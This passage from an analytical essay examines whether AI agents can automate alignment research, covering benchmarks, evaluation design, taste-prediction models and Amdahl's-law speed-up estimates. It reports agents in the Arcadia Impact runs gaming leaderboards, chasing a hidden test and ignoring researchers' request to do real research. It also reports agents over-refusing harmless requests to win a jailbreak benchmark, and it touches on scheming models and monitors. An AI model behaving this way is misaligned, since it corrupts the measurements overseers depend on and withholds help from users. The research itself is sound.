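Moving from the lowest-ranked methods to the middle of the ranking improved behaviour a great deal, but moving from the middle to the top made hardly any difference. The lowest-ranked deception method had a slightly positive benchmark score, but it made the model behave worse than no training at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned all they can from the benchmarks, or that small models may not be able to improve much further. They also warn that four methods per failure are too few to rule out slow, steady improvement. If the benchmarks are the limit, running another 1,000 experiments against them would raise the score without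 making the models much safer.

### From proposing ideas to designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers would then spend their time finding measures that agents can optimise without overfitting, which means learning tricks that only raise the score.

The August study shows how much work this involves. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, the models and the benchmarks. For each benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 of a model's responses to check that the labels were correct and the test drew out the intended behaviour. They rejected models that already did very well or scored so badly that they might lack the ability. They also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents and wrote the instructions for the audits.

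These choices had large effects. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it and 69% on one unseen benchmark, but only 2% on another, and it did worse than the untrained model on a third. Agents that optimised for one jailbreak benchmark often found that refusing more requests was an easy way to score well. In a week-long run on a larger model, the top-scoring version reached 48 but refused too many harmless requests. People had thought to add a check for such refusals, and the best version that passed it scored 21.6. Without the check, the agents would have got the top score by making the model less useful.

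Designing an evaluation is therefore partly problem framing. Agents can probably do much of the engineering, such as writing test questions and keeping answers secret, but someone must also decide what counts as the failure. Chen and colleagues treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms and tested only the first. A team makes the same kind of choice when it picks a definition of deception.

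Carlsmith expects questions such as "is this measuring what I think it's measuring" to come up in ordinary empirical science too. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay concluded from this that developers can't build a good AI scientist by training it mainly on experimental feedback, unless that training also happens to improve its conceptual work.

Moving the bottleneck still helps, because one decision about what to measure can guide hundreds of experiments, so a few people with good judgement can direct far more work than before. But a bad decision then misdirects all of that work. A reader replying to Bowkis and colleagues cited aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. More reliability tests would not have helped, because the mistake was to assume that meeting the specification made the aircraft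 safe. In the reader's account, it took human-factors researchers from outside the engineering teams to explain how pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing.

In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they wrote only that the benchmarks are fixed in advance and replace open-ended judgement. The later wording is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks. The new title also limits the paper's claim to well-characterised failures.

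### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, studied in more detail how agents behave when a score is imperfect. In each run, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings to a shared leaderboard. The team also paused copies of the agents' conversations and asked what they were trying to achieve. Agents can lie, but the answers were often frank.

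In one run, the agents had to teach a model new combinations of concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly for the hidden one. A third had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky result.

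Another run lacked a good measure of quality. The agents had to write an essay arguing that Claude's opinions had taken hold among AI safety researchers, and language models graded it. The agents worked out that the grades were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text, and after about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed. If grades for one text have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 100 identical submissions will score about 7.5 points above the average. The team asked the agents to do real research instead, but the agents kept to their original instruction to maximise the score. One agent that restarted with no memory of the contest began to collect new evidence, but went back to chasing the score when it lost first place. The team thinks that fixing the essay's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

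The most successful run is evidence that AI agents can design evaluations too. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that later training would not remove. Their first attempts reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used these to find a method that worked. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run with one fewer agent. The team thinks that having no score left to improve freed the agents to pursue what the researchers actually wanted.

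This result suggests that agents can take over part of evaluation design once people have stated the aim well. But it comes from only one task, whose goal was clear even though its score was useless. Deciding which property matters is also harder than making a test of a known property more difficult. The agents' descriptions of their work became almost incomprehensible as the run went on, which made it hard to confirm what they had done.

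### When volume is enough

Volume can replace taste only if the score is valid, and poor taste makes the score's errors more costly. Suppose a score accepts every good idea and also 5% of bad ones. If 30% of a researcher's ideas are good, the share of accepted ideas that are good is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.90$$

If only 2% of an agent's ideas are good, the share is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29$$

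The same score that works well for the researcher would mislead the agent most of the time. Repeating the test removes errors due to chance, but it doesn't help if the benchmark rewards the wrong thing. In that case, each further experiment gives the agent another opportunity to exploit the flaw.

Trials also have to be short. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one chip. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for three days, the same number of attempts would take 450 days on one chip, or 90 days on five. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities because harder failures may emerge only in long tasks. They propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones. This approach would still require taste, which the forecasting model would have to supply.

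Finally, mistakes must do little harm. A failed attempt to make a two-billion-parameter model less sycophantic only wastes some computing time, so the agents could fail in nearly all of their attempts without harming anyone. Wrongly concluding that an advanced model is safe to deploy could be far more harmful. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, which makes it dangerous to select the most convincing of many safety arguments. Work on jailbreaks or sycophancy in today's models meets all three conditions fairly well, but research on whether a future model is scheming may meet none.

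## Training models to judge research better

An agent that could predict which experiments will fail would not have to run them. People learn to make such predictions from experience, and developers could train a model the same way if they had enough past research labeled with how well it turned out. The labels can come from experimental results, citations or experts.

### Learning from experimental results

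Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a single paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They counted the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks as the winner. A language model summarised each method without its results. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to name the winner and gave it a tool for finding and summarising older papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included a method that came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

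The model saw each pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if it was the same both times. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. Training it to write out its reasoning first brought no improvement.

Wen, Si and colleagues also had 25 researchers judge 45 difficult pairs from language processing, with five judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%). If the two scores vary independently, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that the model beats experts. On 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, the model got 21 right. The evidence that training improves the model is much stronger because it comes from the full test set.

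Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also reached 77% in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using a model of only eight billion parameters trained on pairs from language-processing leaderboards. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5 without this training. Random guessing would give 25% under the both-orders rule. The new pairs also included some with closer results, so the change of field may not explain the whole drop.

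Some of their models predicted well but gave useless reasons. One stopped writing any reasoning during reinforcement learning, and when they penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Another gave "more recent" as a reason for choosing ideas, although the descriptions contained no dates. A capabilities team could still use such a model to choose experiments. An alignment team often needs the reasons too, since it has to judge whether they will still hold for a more capable model.

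General-purpose models have since become better at this without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) tested five of them on 269 proposed changes to small machine learning projects. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

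Relevant experience still helps a great deal. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let models read records of past experiments before ranking new ones. On one set of pretraining experiments, the correlation between 13 models' rankings and the real results ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without the records, and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Records from other pretraining projects also helped, but less. To do the same for alignment, somebody would first have to build a large collection of experiments whose results people trust.

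### From judging ideas to proposing them

Developers can also use predicted results as rewards for a model that proposes experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for capabilities research. They estimated that a typical training run would need results for 25,600 proposals. Running real experiments to get those results, at 45 hours of computing each, would cost over $16 million.

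They had GPT-6 Sol predict the results instead, and gave it records of 100 real experiments to read. At three points in training, they ran some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated most highly and added the true results to its records, which took another 100 experiments. Before training, the average proposal from Qwen3.8-27B, the proposing model, raised the loss on standard language models by 0.008 bits per byte (cross-entropy loss per byte of text). After training, its average proposal lowered the loss by 0.017, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's own proposals.

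The extra experiments were essential. Without them, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at first but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. For example, it overrated one change to how a small model called NanoChat learns. The proposing model learned to suggest that change more often, from 30% to 79% of its NanoChat proposals, even though a real run showed that the change made NanoChat worse. When Lin and colleagues added real results, this fell to 8%.

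An AI judge used to train alignment taste may start out useful and become misleading as another model learns to get high scores from it. Lin and colleagues could correct their judge because every real run measured the loss they cared about. An alignment experiment usually measures only a proxy, so repeated corrections would keep the judge accurate only about that proxy.

### Predicting misalignment

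Prediction has also had some success in alignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a failure such as deception or sycophancy noticeably more common. They tested forecasters on new datasets and on models more capable than any used in training.

They scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the untrained models, with 0.65, and an open model fine-tuned on the task reached 0.68. A forecaster that split the problem into parts reached 0.80. It used the formula

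$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b)}}$$

where p is the predicted probability that the failure increases. Here α is how often that failure had appeared in earlier training runs, and b is how often the model already showed it before fine-tuning. An AI auditor read the dataset to estimate γ, how coherently the data encourages that failure, and B, how strongly it encourages misbehaviour in general. The fitted weights relied almost entirely on B.

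In these questions, "failure" meant choosing the misaligned answer more often in multiple-choice tests. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those tests but showed little advantage in open-ended Petri audits. Training on results can therefore carry over to alignment, but the model learns to predict whatever the researchers measured.

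### Learning from citations

Citation counts are available for millions of papers at almost no cost. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to make 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper was cited much more than the other. The paper's model, Scientific Judge, was trained to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and predict which paper was cited more. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

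Training raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Scientific Judge from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training set. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, and by a smaller amount in mathematics. Scientific Judge also became better at predicting peer-review scores, so it had learned more than how to predict citations.

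Abstracts usually report what a study found, so Scientific Judge may partly be recognising work that has already succeeded. When *TastyBench* removed the results from summaries of papers, untrained models could barely predict citations.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes follow-up ideas to a given paper. Scientific Thinker wrote a group of G ideas, Scientific Judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

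$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of idea } i}{G-1}$$

A panel of three other language models rated the larger trained model's ideas above those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with an ordinary model that had not been trained on citations, the figure was still 73%. Most of the gain therefore came from optimising for a language model's judgments. The panel also consisted of language models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

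A judge trained on citations to alignment papers might help an agent avoid proposals that no one would read, but it would also learn the literature's bias towards tractable problems.

### Learning from experts

Expert preferences come closer to what an alignment team wants, but they are expensive. The researchers who labelled TASTE spent about 90 hours rating and discussing proposals to produce 92 usable pairs. At that pace, 6,000 pairs would take about 5,900 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, the rate researchers received in the experiment on ten alignment failures, the labels would cost about $880,000. Reusing proposals more often would reduce the cost by almost half.

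An AI company could easily afford that. Finding enough experienced alignment researchers with the time would be harder, and the labels would cover only pairs that someone had a strong opinion about.

Personalised models need far fewer labels from each expert. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven quantum algorithms researchers each compare 15 pairs of proposals. Their system started with a general model of what researchers value, based on six criteria such as novelty and depth, and adjusted it to each person. It could reproduce different researchers' opposite preferences about the same pair. Developers could use this approach to preserve the views of rival schools in alignment instead of averaging them, though they would still have to decide whose advice to follow.

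More labels also can't correct a mistake that all the experts make. Suppose five experts judge each pair, and each is right 80% of the time, independently. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time. But if all five wrongly believe that some technique will work on future models, they will all vote the wrong way whenever a comparison depends on that belief, and a model trained on their votes will learn the same belief.

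A study by Wen, Si and colleagues offers some evidence of such shared errors. Mathematically complex but ineffective ideas often misled the human experts, while the model trained on results did not have this weakness. If the model had been trained on the experts' preferences instead, it would probably have learned the same weakness.

### Training on an easier task

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two other ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. One is to train them on a related task that people can score, and rely on the skill to generalise. For example, developers might want an agent that can design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which might teach it what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly.

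It is hard to find out whether this worked. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn the quirks of the tests. To check, people would have to judge its new experiments, the task they already couldn't supervise. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way to evaluate the hard task directly.

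*Alignment Forecasting* compared scores on multiple-choice tests with a Petri audit and found that gains on the tests hardly carried over to the audit. That check would not work for an advanced model that recognises audits, and researchers would have no better measure to compare its test scores with.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying generalisation on research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. A model could train on easier tasks and then make judgements about those projects, which researchers could check against the known results. This would show whether the training transfers to the kinds of alignment research that people have already completed.

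### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other approach is scalable oversight, in which people use AI help or a structured procedure to supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Developers can then use the improved judgement as a reward. One such procedure is debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. The person may only have to settle one point on which the whole argument depends.

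Suppose a paper concludes that a model is not scheming. One debater objects that the model could tell from a file name that it was being tested. The judge can check the file name and the model's transcript without assessing the rest of the paper. A debater rewarded for valid objections would have a reason to look for flaws that human reviewers miss.

Many disputes can't be narrowed down to something as easy to check as a file name. The debaters may disagree about whether an experiment on a deliberately misaligned practice model is relevant to a new, more capable model, and human experts may disagree too. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting up a judgement is still useful if people find the parts easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

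Combining judgments of the parts can also introduce errors. Debate usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if every step is sound, but a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may depend on one another. In the earlier example of ten papers that share an assumption, a judge could correctly approve every paper and still underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of 36.

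Bowkis and colleagues propose giving people a few studies to check instead of thousands, so that they could examine each one more closely. An agent would design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research had found, and its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. But if the original research shared a mistake, the agent would still score well for studies that reproduced it.

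### Whether broader training will be enough

Some people expect that developers won't need these methods. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will also improve performance on other tasks. They reply that models' successes on fuzzy tasks have come where people could give reliable feedback. Trehan and Chopra observe that researchers have to choose an open-ended direction before they have a verifiable objective, so verifiable tasks also leave out an important part of research.

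General training seems to have improved models' judgement of research, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025, general-purpose models were close to guessing when they compared research ideas. Opus 5.5 can now predict many machine learning results, although the tests are too different to compare directly. Models have also steadily improved at rating philosophical arguments. In *Alignment Forecasting*, however, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time on a balanced set of questions, no better than guessing, even though both are newer than the best untrained forecaster, Opus 4.6.

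None of this settles the question, because companies rarely disclose what they trained a model on. A good experiment would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one practised on many more kinds of verifiable task. Neither would receive human ratings of research. Both would then predict the results of new alignment experiments and look for errors planted in papers. If the copy with broader training did better at both, and kept its lead as the tasks became less like its training, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's view. If it improved only at coding and mathematics, developers would have a good reason to invest in the other methods.

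### Better taste for capabilities research

Methods that improve research taste may speed up capabilities research at least as much as alignment research. Lin and colleagues present their work as a possible step towards self-improving AI systems. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a model choose the most promising of 15 candidate programs before an agent ran anything. With this help, agents working on machine learning problems needed about 15 hours to match what they otherwise achieved in 24.

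An alignment team could use the same method to choose between ways to reduce sycophancy. But capabilities teams have far more experiments with reliable scores, so they can probably train better judges sooner.

Labels on alignment questions should help alignment research more than capabilities research, although capabilities teams could copy the collection method. The most useful labels for this purpose would cover judgements that capabilities teams rarely have to make, such as whether a finding about a model deliberately made misaligned for study applies to a model that became misaligned by accident.

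## How much weak taste would slow alignment research

If developers can't soon train good research taste into models, people will have to keep making the judgements that agents get wrong. Agents could still speed up alignment research by doing the rest of the work faster, but human judgement would limit the overall speedup. Anthropic described a simple case of this in June 2026, when human code review became the new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

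### Amdahl's law for research

Computer engineers calculate such limits with Amdahl's law. Suppose that before AI helped, a share s of researchers' time went into work that needs taste, such as choosing the question and interpreting results, and the rest went into execution. If AI makes the taste work a times faster and execution b times faster, a project that took one unit of time now takes s/a + (1 − s)/b. The total speed-up is therefore

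$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{a} + \dfrac{1-s}{b}}$$

Nobody has measured these quantities for alignment research, so the values below are only illustrative. Suppose taste work takes up 10% of the time in machine learning engineering and 40% in alignment research, and AI makes execution 20 times faster but taste work only 1.5 times faster. A 100-day alignment project then needs 40/1.5 = 26.7 days of taste work and 60/20 = 3 days of execution, or 29.7 days in all. A 100-day engineering project needs 11.2 days. The table also shows the case where AI makes taste work five times faster.

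| | Taste work 1.5 times faster | Taste work 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering (s = 0.1) | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Alignment research (s = 0.4) | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Engineering speed-up divided by alignment speed-up | 2.7 | 1.7 |

In the 29.7-day alignment project, taste work takes 90% of the time that remains, so better coding agents would hardly help. Even if execution took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.5/0.4 = 3.75. If AI doubles the speed of taste work, as Africa guesses it might for formalisation, the alignment speed-up is 4.3.

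A share of 40% may be too high for much of the field. Leike says taste-based decisions take up very little of the team's time, and Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. With s at 5%, the speed-up would be 12.4 times. A theorist who spends 90% of the time working out what to ask would go only 1.7 times faster. These differences within alignment are larger than the difference between the table's two rows.

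### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of judgement. But when automated alignment researchers have a score to follow, they can try many ideas, which turns work that needs taste into execution and lowers s.

People also change what they work on when some of it starts to take less time. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project still needed the same amount of code and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. Yet Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI may have sped up the other work too, and its code may be longer, but engineers also took on jobs they would have skipped before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken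 a person four years. Such extra work is usually worth less than the work people would have done anyway, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The most serious problem for alignment is that the formula counts every finished project as progress, whatever its topic. Suppose the alignment team hands its taste work to agents as well, which raises its speed-up from 3.4 times to 20 times. This is worthwhile only if the average project that agents direct is worth at least 3.4/20, or 17%, of one that people direct. Agents may easily meet that standard in work on jailbreak defences, but in a safety assessment, a project that reaches a convincing wrong answer could do more harm than good.

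### An estimate from interpretability

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by an interpretability researcher, gives a rare estimate for a specific alignment project, which tries to split a neural network into simpler parts. The team had spent most of its time in a loop of training toy models with many different settings, looking at the metrics, thinking about what was going wrong, and then trying more settings or changing the training method.

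The researcher expected that 6 to 12 months of tool improvements, without better models, would make this work three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier. Many agents would each repeat the loop a few times, and people would review a selection of the results and suggestions. The researcher thought the models of the time were too weak to design good changes to the training method. But a strong researcher who sees several mediocre suggestions may notice the underlying problem, so agents with weak taste can still slightly speed up work that depends on taste.

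Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times for the project's current work. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs took more than three hours instead of less than one, the metrics were less clear, and the team had to think harder about which variants made sense. The original estimate still seemed right for the earlier work.

If agents do the routine work 20 times faster and leave everything else as it was, Amdahl's law implies that everything else made up 21% of the work when the overall speed-up was fourfold, and 55% when it was 1.75. Some of that increase is time spent waiting for longer runs, which has nothing to do with taste, and both estimates are one person's guesses. Still, they suggest that a single value of s for alignment research would be misleading, since s can more than double within one project.

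### Comparing ten research areas

A forecaster on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, tried to predict which research areas AI would speed up tenfold first. They rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, based on personal judgement and the answers of three AI models. A rating of 10 means a factor strongly favours automation. The table shows the average for each group of areas.

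| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour, more than computing, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine work more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
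| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The forecaster concluded that most capabilities areas would reach a tenfold speed-up before most safety areas. The main exception was better algorithms for pretraining, where a shortage of computing power holds researchers back. Poor feedback lowers the weighted average for safety research by about 1.2 points, but safety's smaller need for computing power raises it by about 1.1. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the weight given to computing power, and the forecaster was very unsure of the weights.

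Adding up ratings also hides bottlenecks. Alignment theory got 1.4 for feedback and 10 for being limited by labour, and that 10 makes up almost three quarters of its total. But extra labour helps little if nobody can tell whether it is making progress. Under Amdahl's law, a very slow step limits the speed of the whole project however fast the other steps are, which seems closer to how research works.

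One reader thought the forecast was unfair to safety research for a different reason. As models learn to handle tasks that take weeks or months, capabilities researchers will need equally long tests to see whether a change helped. This could slow their work considerably, although cross-entropy loss would remain a quick measure for pretraining. Many safety questions would still need only tasks of minutes or hours, but some alignment failures may appear only in long tasks, and studying those would require long tests too.

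### Experiment selection in forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress have treated taste as a bottleneck for some time. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how much AI would accelerate capabilities research, in support of the AI 2027 scenario. They separated experiment selection, which includes interpreting results, from implementation, and expected AI to master implementation first because coding is easier to evaluate and has more training data.

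Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that a "superhuman coder" would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but progress in algorithms only 5 times faster, because people would still choose and discuss experiments, and everyone would still wait for them to run. They reached the 5 by estimating several effects separately. Under Amdahl's law, it would mean that about 19% of the original work had not sped up at all, if the rest became 100 times faster. Once AI also matches the best human researchers at everything else, they estimate that progress in algorithms would be 25 times faster.

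They didn't expect weak taste to last long. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be about as good as the best researchers. Otherwise, they thought people working alone would need about four years to close the gap, and that AI help would cut this to a few months. They also gave a 30% chance that closing it would require new science, perhaps because research is much harder to evaluate than code. That possibility matters most for alignment research, which is even harder to evaluate.

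*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the size of the later speed-ups, which reach 2,000-fold for superintelligence. Together they compress well over a century of human work into about a year, and any step that AI cannot accelerate would prevent this. One reply is that Kokotajlo and Lifland define each milestone by the AI's weakest skill, so a system that is still bad at choosing experiments wouldn't qualify. This answers the objection about human bottlenecks, but it makes the milestones harder to reach and doesn't address the time that experiments take to run. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how a 2,500-fold speed-up might arise, with experiments chosen 10 times better and 5 times as much learned from each. Those two gains multiply to 50, so another factor of 50 would have to come from things like fewer bugs and smaller experiments.

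In December 2025, the forecasters replaced this work with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier work did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point. The new model treats automating research taste as a separate stage after coding. It defines research effort as taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments, so weak taste slows progress without capping it. For example, a company that runs 20 times as many experiments, each a quarter as valuable, has five times the research effort.

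However, computing power limits the number of experiments. The forecasters expect that once AI has automated coding, a company will gain less and less from better coding, and that the fastest progress would come from better taste. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* likewise treats improving taste as a way to speed up research without adding more AI researchers, since adding them may bring diminishing returns.

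METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate taste from engineering, and it criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on uncertain inputs, one of which can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. None of these forecasts estimates a speed-up for alignment research, so they are more useful for showing how taste could matter than for judging how much it does.

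### Speed-ups inside Anthropic

Anthropic's internal figures are more concrete but measure different things. In March 2026, the company asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why such answers are hard to interpret. People may be faster at the tasks they now do with AI, but some of those tasks weren't worth doing before AI. A stricter measure is how much faster the whole staff would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to match the benefit of AI. The paper's rough guess was only 1.55x.

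Faster staff would also need more computing power to run more experiments. Redwood Research assumes that progress in algorithms grows with staff speed to the power 0.55, and that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. Staff who worked four times faster would then accelerate AI progress by about

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.8$$

A shortage of computing power could narrow the gap between engineering and alignment research. In the first example, engineers worked 9 times faster and alignment researchers 3.4 times faster. If progress scales as the speedup raised to the power 0.55, engineering progress rises 3.3-fold. If alignment depends less on computing power and its exponent is 0.7, its progress rises 2.4-fold. Engineering's advantage then falls from a factor of 2.7 to 1.4. The 0.7 is only a guess, but weak taste might leave alignment less far behind engineering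 than Amdahl's law alone suggests.

The best-known figure measures share of work rather than speed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the estimate by rating internal work records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no work at the next level up, where an AI would identify a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement.

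So Claude can lead a project whose question came from a person, which makes the 26% weak evidence about taste. The 26% also can't be converted into a speed-up. If Claude's share took people no time and nothing else changed, work would go 1.35 times faster (1/0.74), but Claude also helps with most of the other 74%. Anthropic's figures suggest that safety teams use agents heavily. In one week in July, safety work got about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI drove.

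METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

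A company can therefore roughly double its pace while people still supply much of the judgement. This supports Anthropic's argument that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good taste, because each person could direct far more work. Anthropic reasons that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with major new ideas arriving years apart. This reasoning seems right for capabilities but is less convincing for the parts of alignment where researchers can't see what has broken.

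### Dividing the work between people and agents

Amdahl's law shows where extra effort would help an alignment team most. The table varies the earlier example one value at a time.

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| None (s = 0.4, a = 1.5, b = 20) | 3.4 |
| Agents execute twice as fast (b = 40) | 3.6 |
| Half as much of the work needs taste (s = 0.2) | 5.8 |
| Taste work goes twice as fast (a = 3) | 6.1 |

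People who consider taste the main constraint advise researchers to focus on direction and framing, and to use agents to get answers sooner. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* recommends combining the strengths of people and AI to shorten researchers' feedback loops, rather than waiting for agents that can do everything. This would raise a. A researcher who learns by evening that the morning's question was badly posed can ask a better one the next day. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advises people in some fields to spend much of their time writing well-scoped proposals for agents to carry out later, particularly for projects that can run in parallel.

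People who expect volume to make up for taste would invest in evaluations that agents can optimise, which lowers s. Wen and colleagues drew this lesson from their experiments, and the EA Forum forecaster also wants researchers to turn more safety problems into scores. The Apollo researcher agrees, and asks which safety method would reliably give better results if someone spent $1 billion of computing on it. One candidate is training monitors, models that watch other models for misbehaviour. An attacking model tries to complete harmless stand-ins for harmful actions, and the monitor tries to catch it. If researchers design the task well, a program can check afterwards whether the attack succeeded, for example by looking for certain text in a file. Agents could then improve the monitor through thousands of rounds without anyone judging each one.

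The two kinds of advice conflict mainly over how a few experienced people should spend their time. Where researchers already agree on what a failure looks like, as with jailbreaks, designing evaluations is probably the better use of that time. Researchers still disagree about how to define scheming, so work on the definition should come first, because a score would mostly entrench one team's guess.

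Handing all the execution to agents could also weaken the judgement people are supposed to contribute. If intuition comes from feedback, as Nanda describes, someone who reads only agents' summaries of 200 experiments may learn less than from running five themselves. A sensible team would have its researchers keep predicting results before agents report them and look closely at some of the raw data, even though this slows the work.
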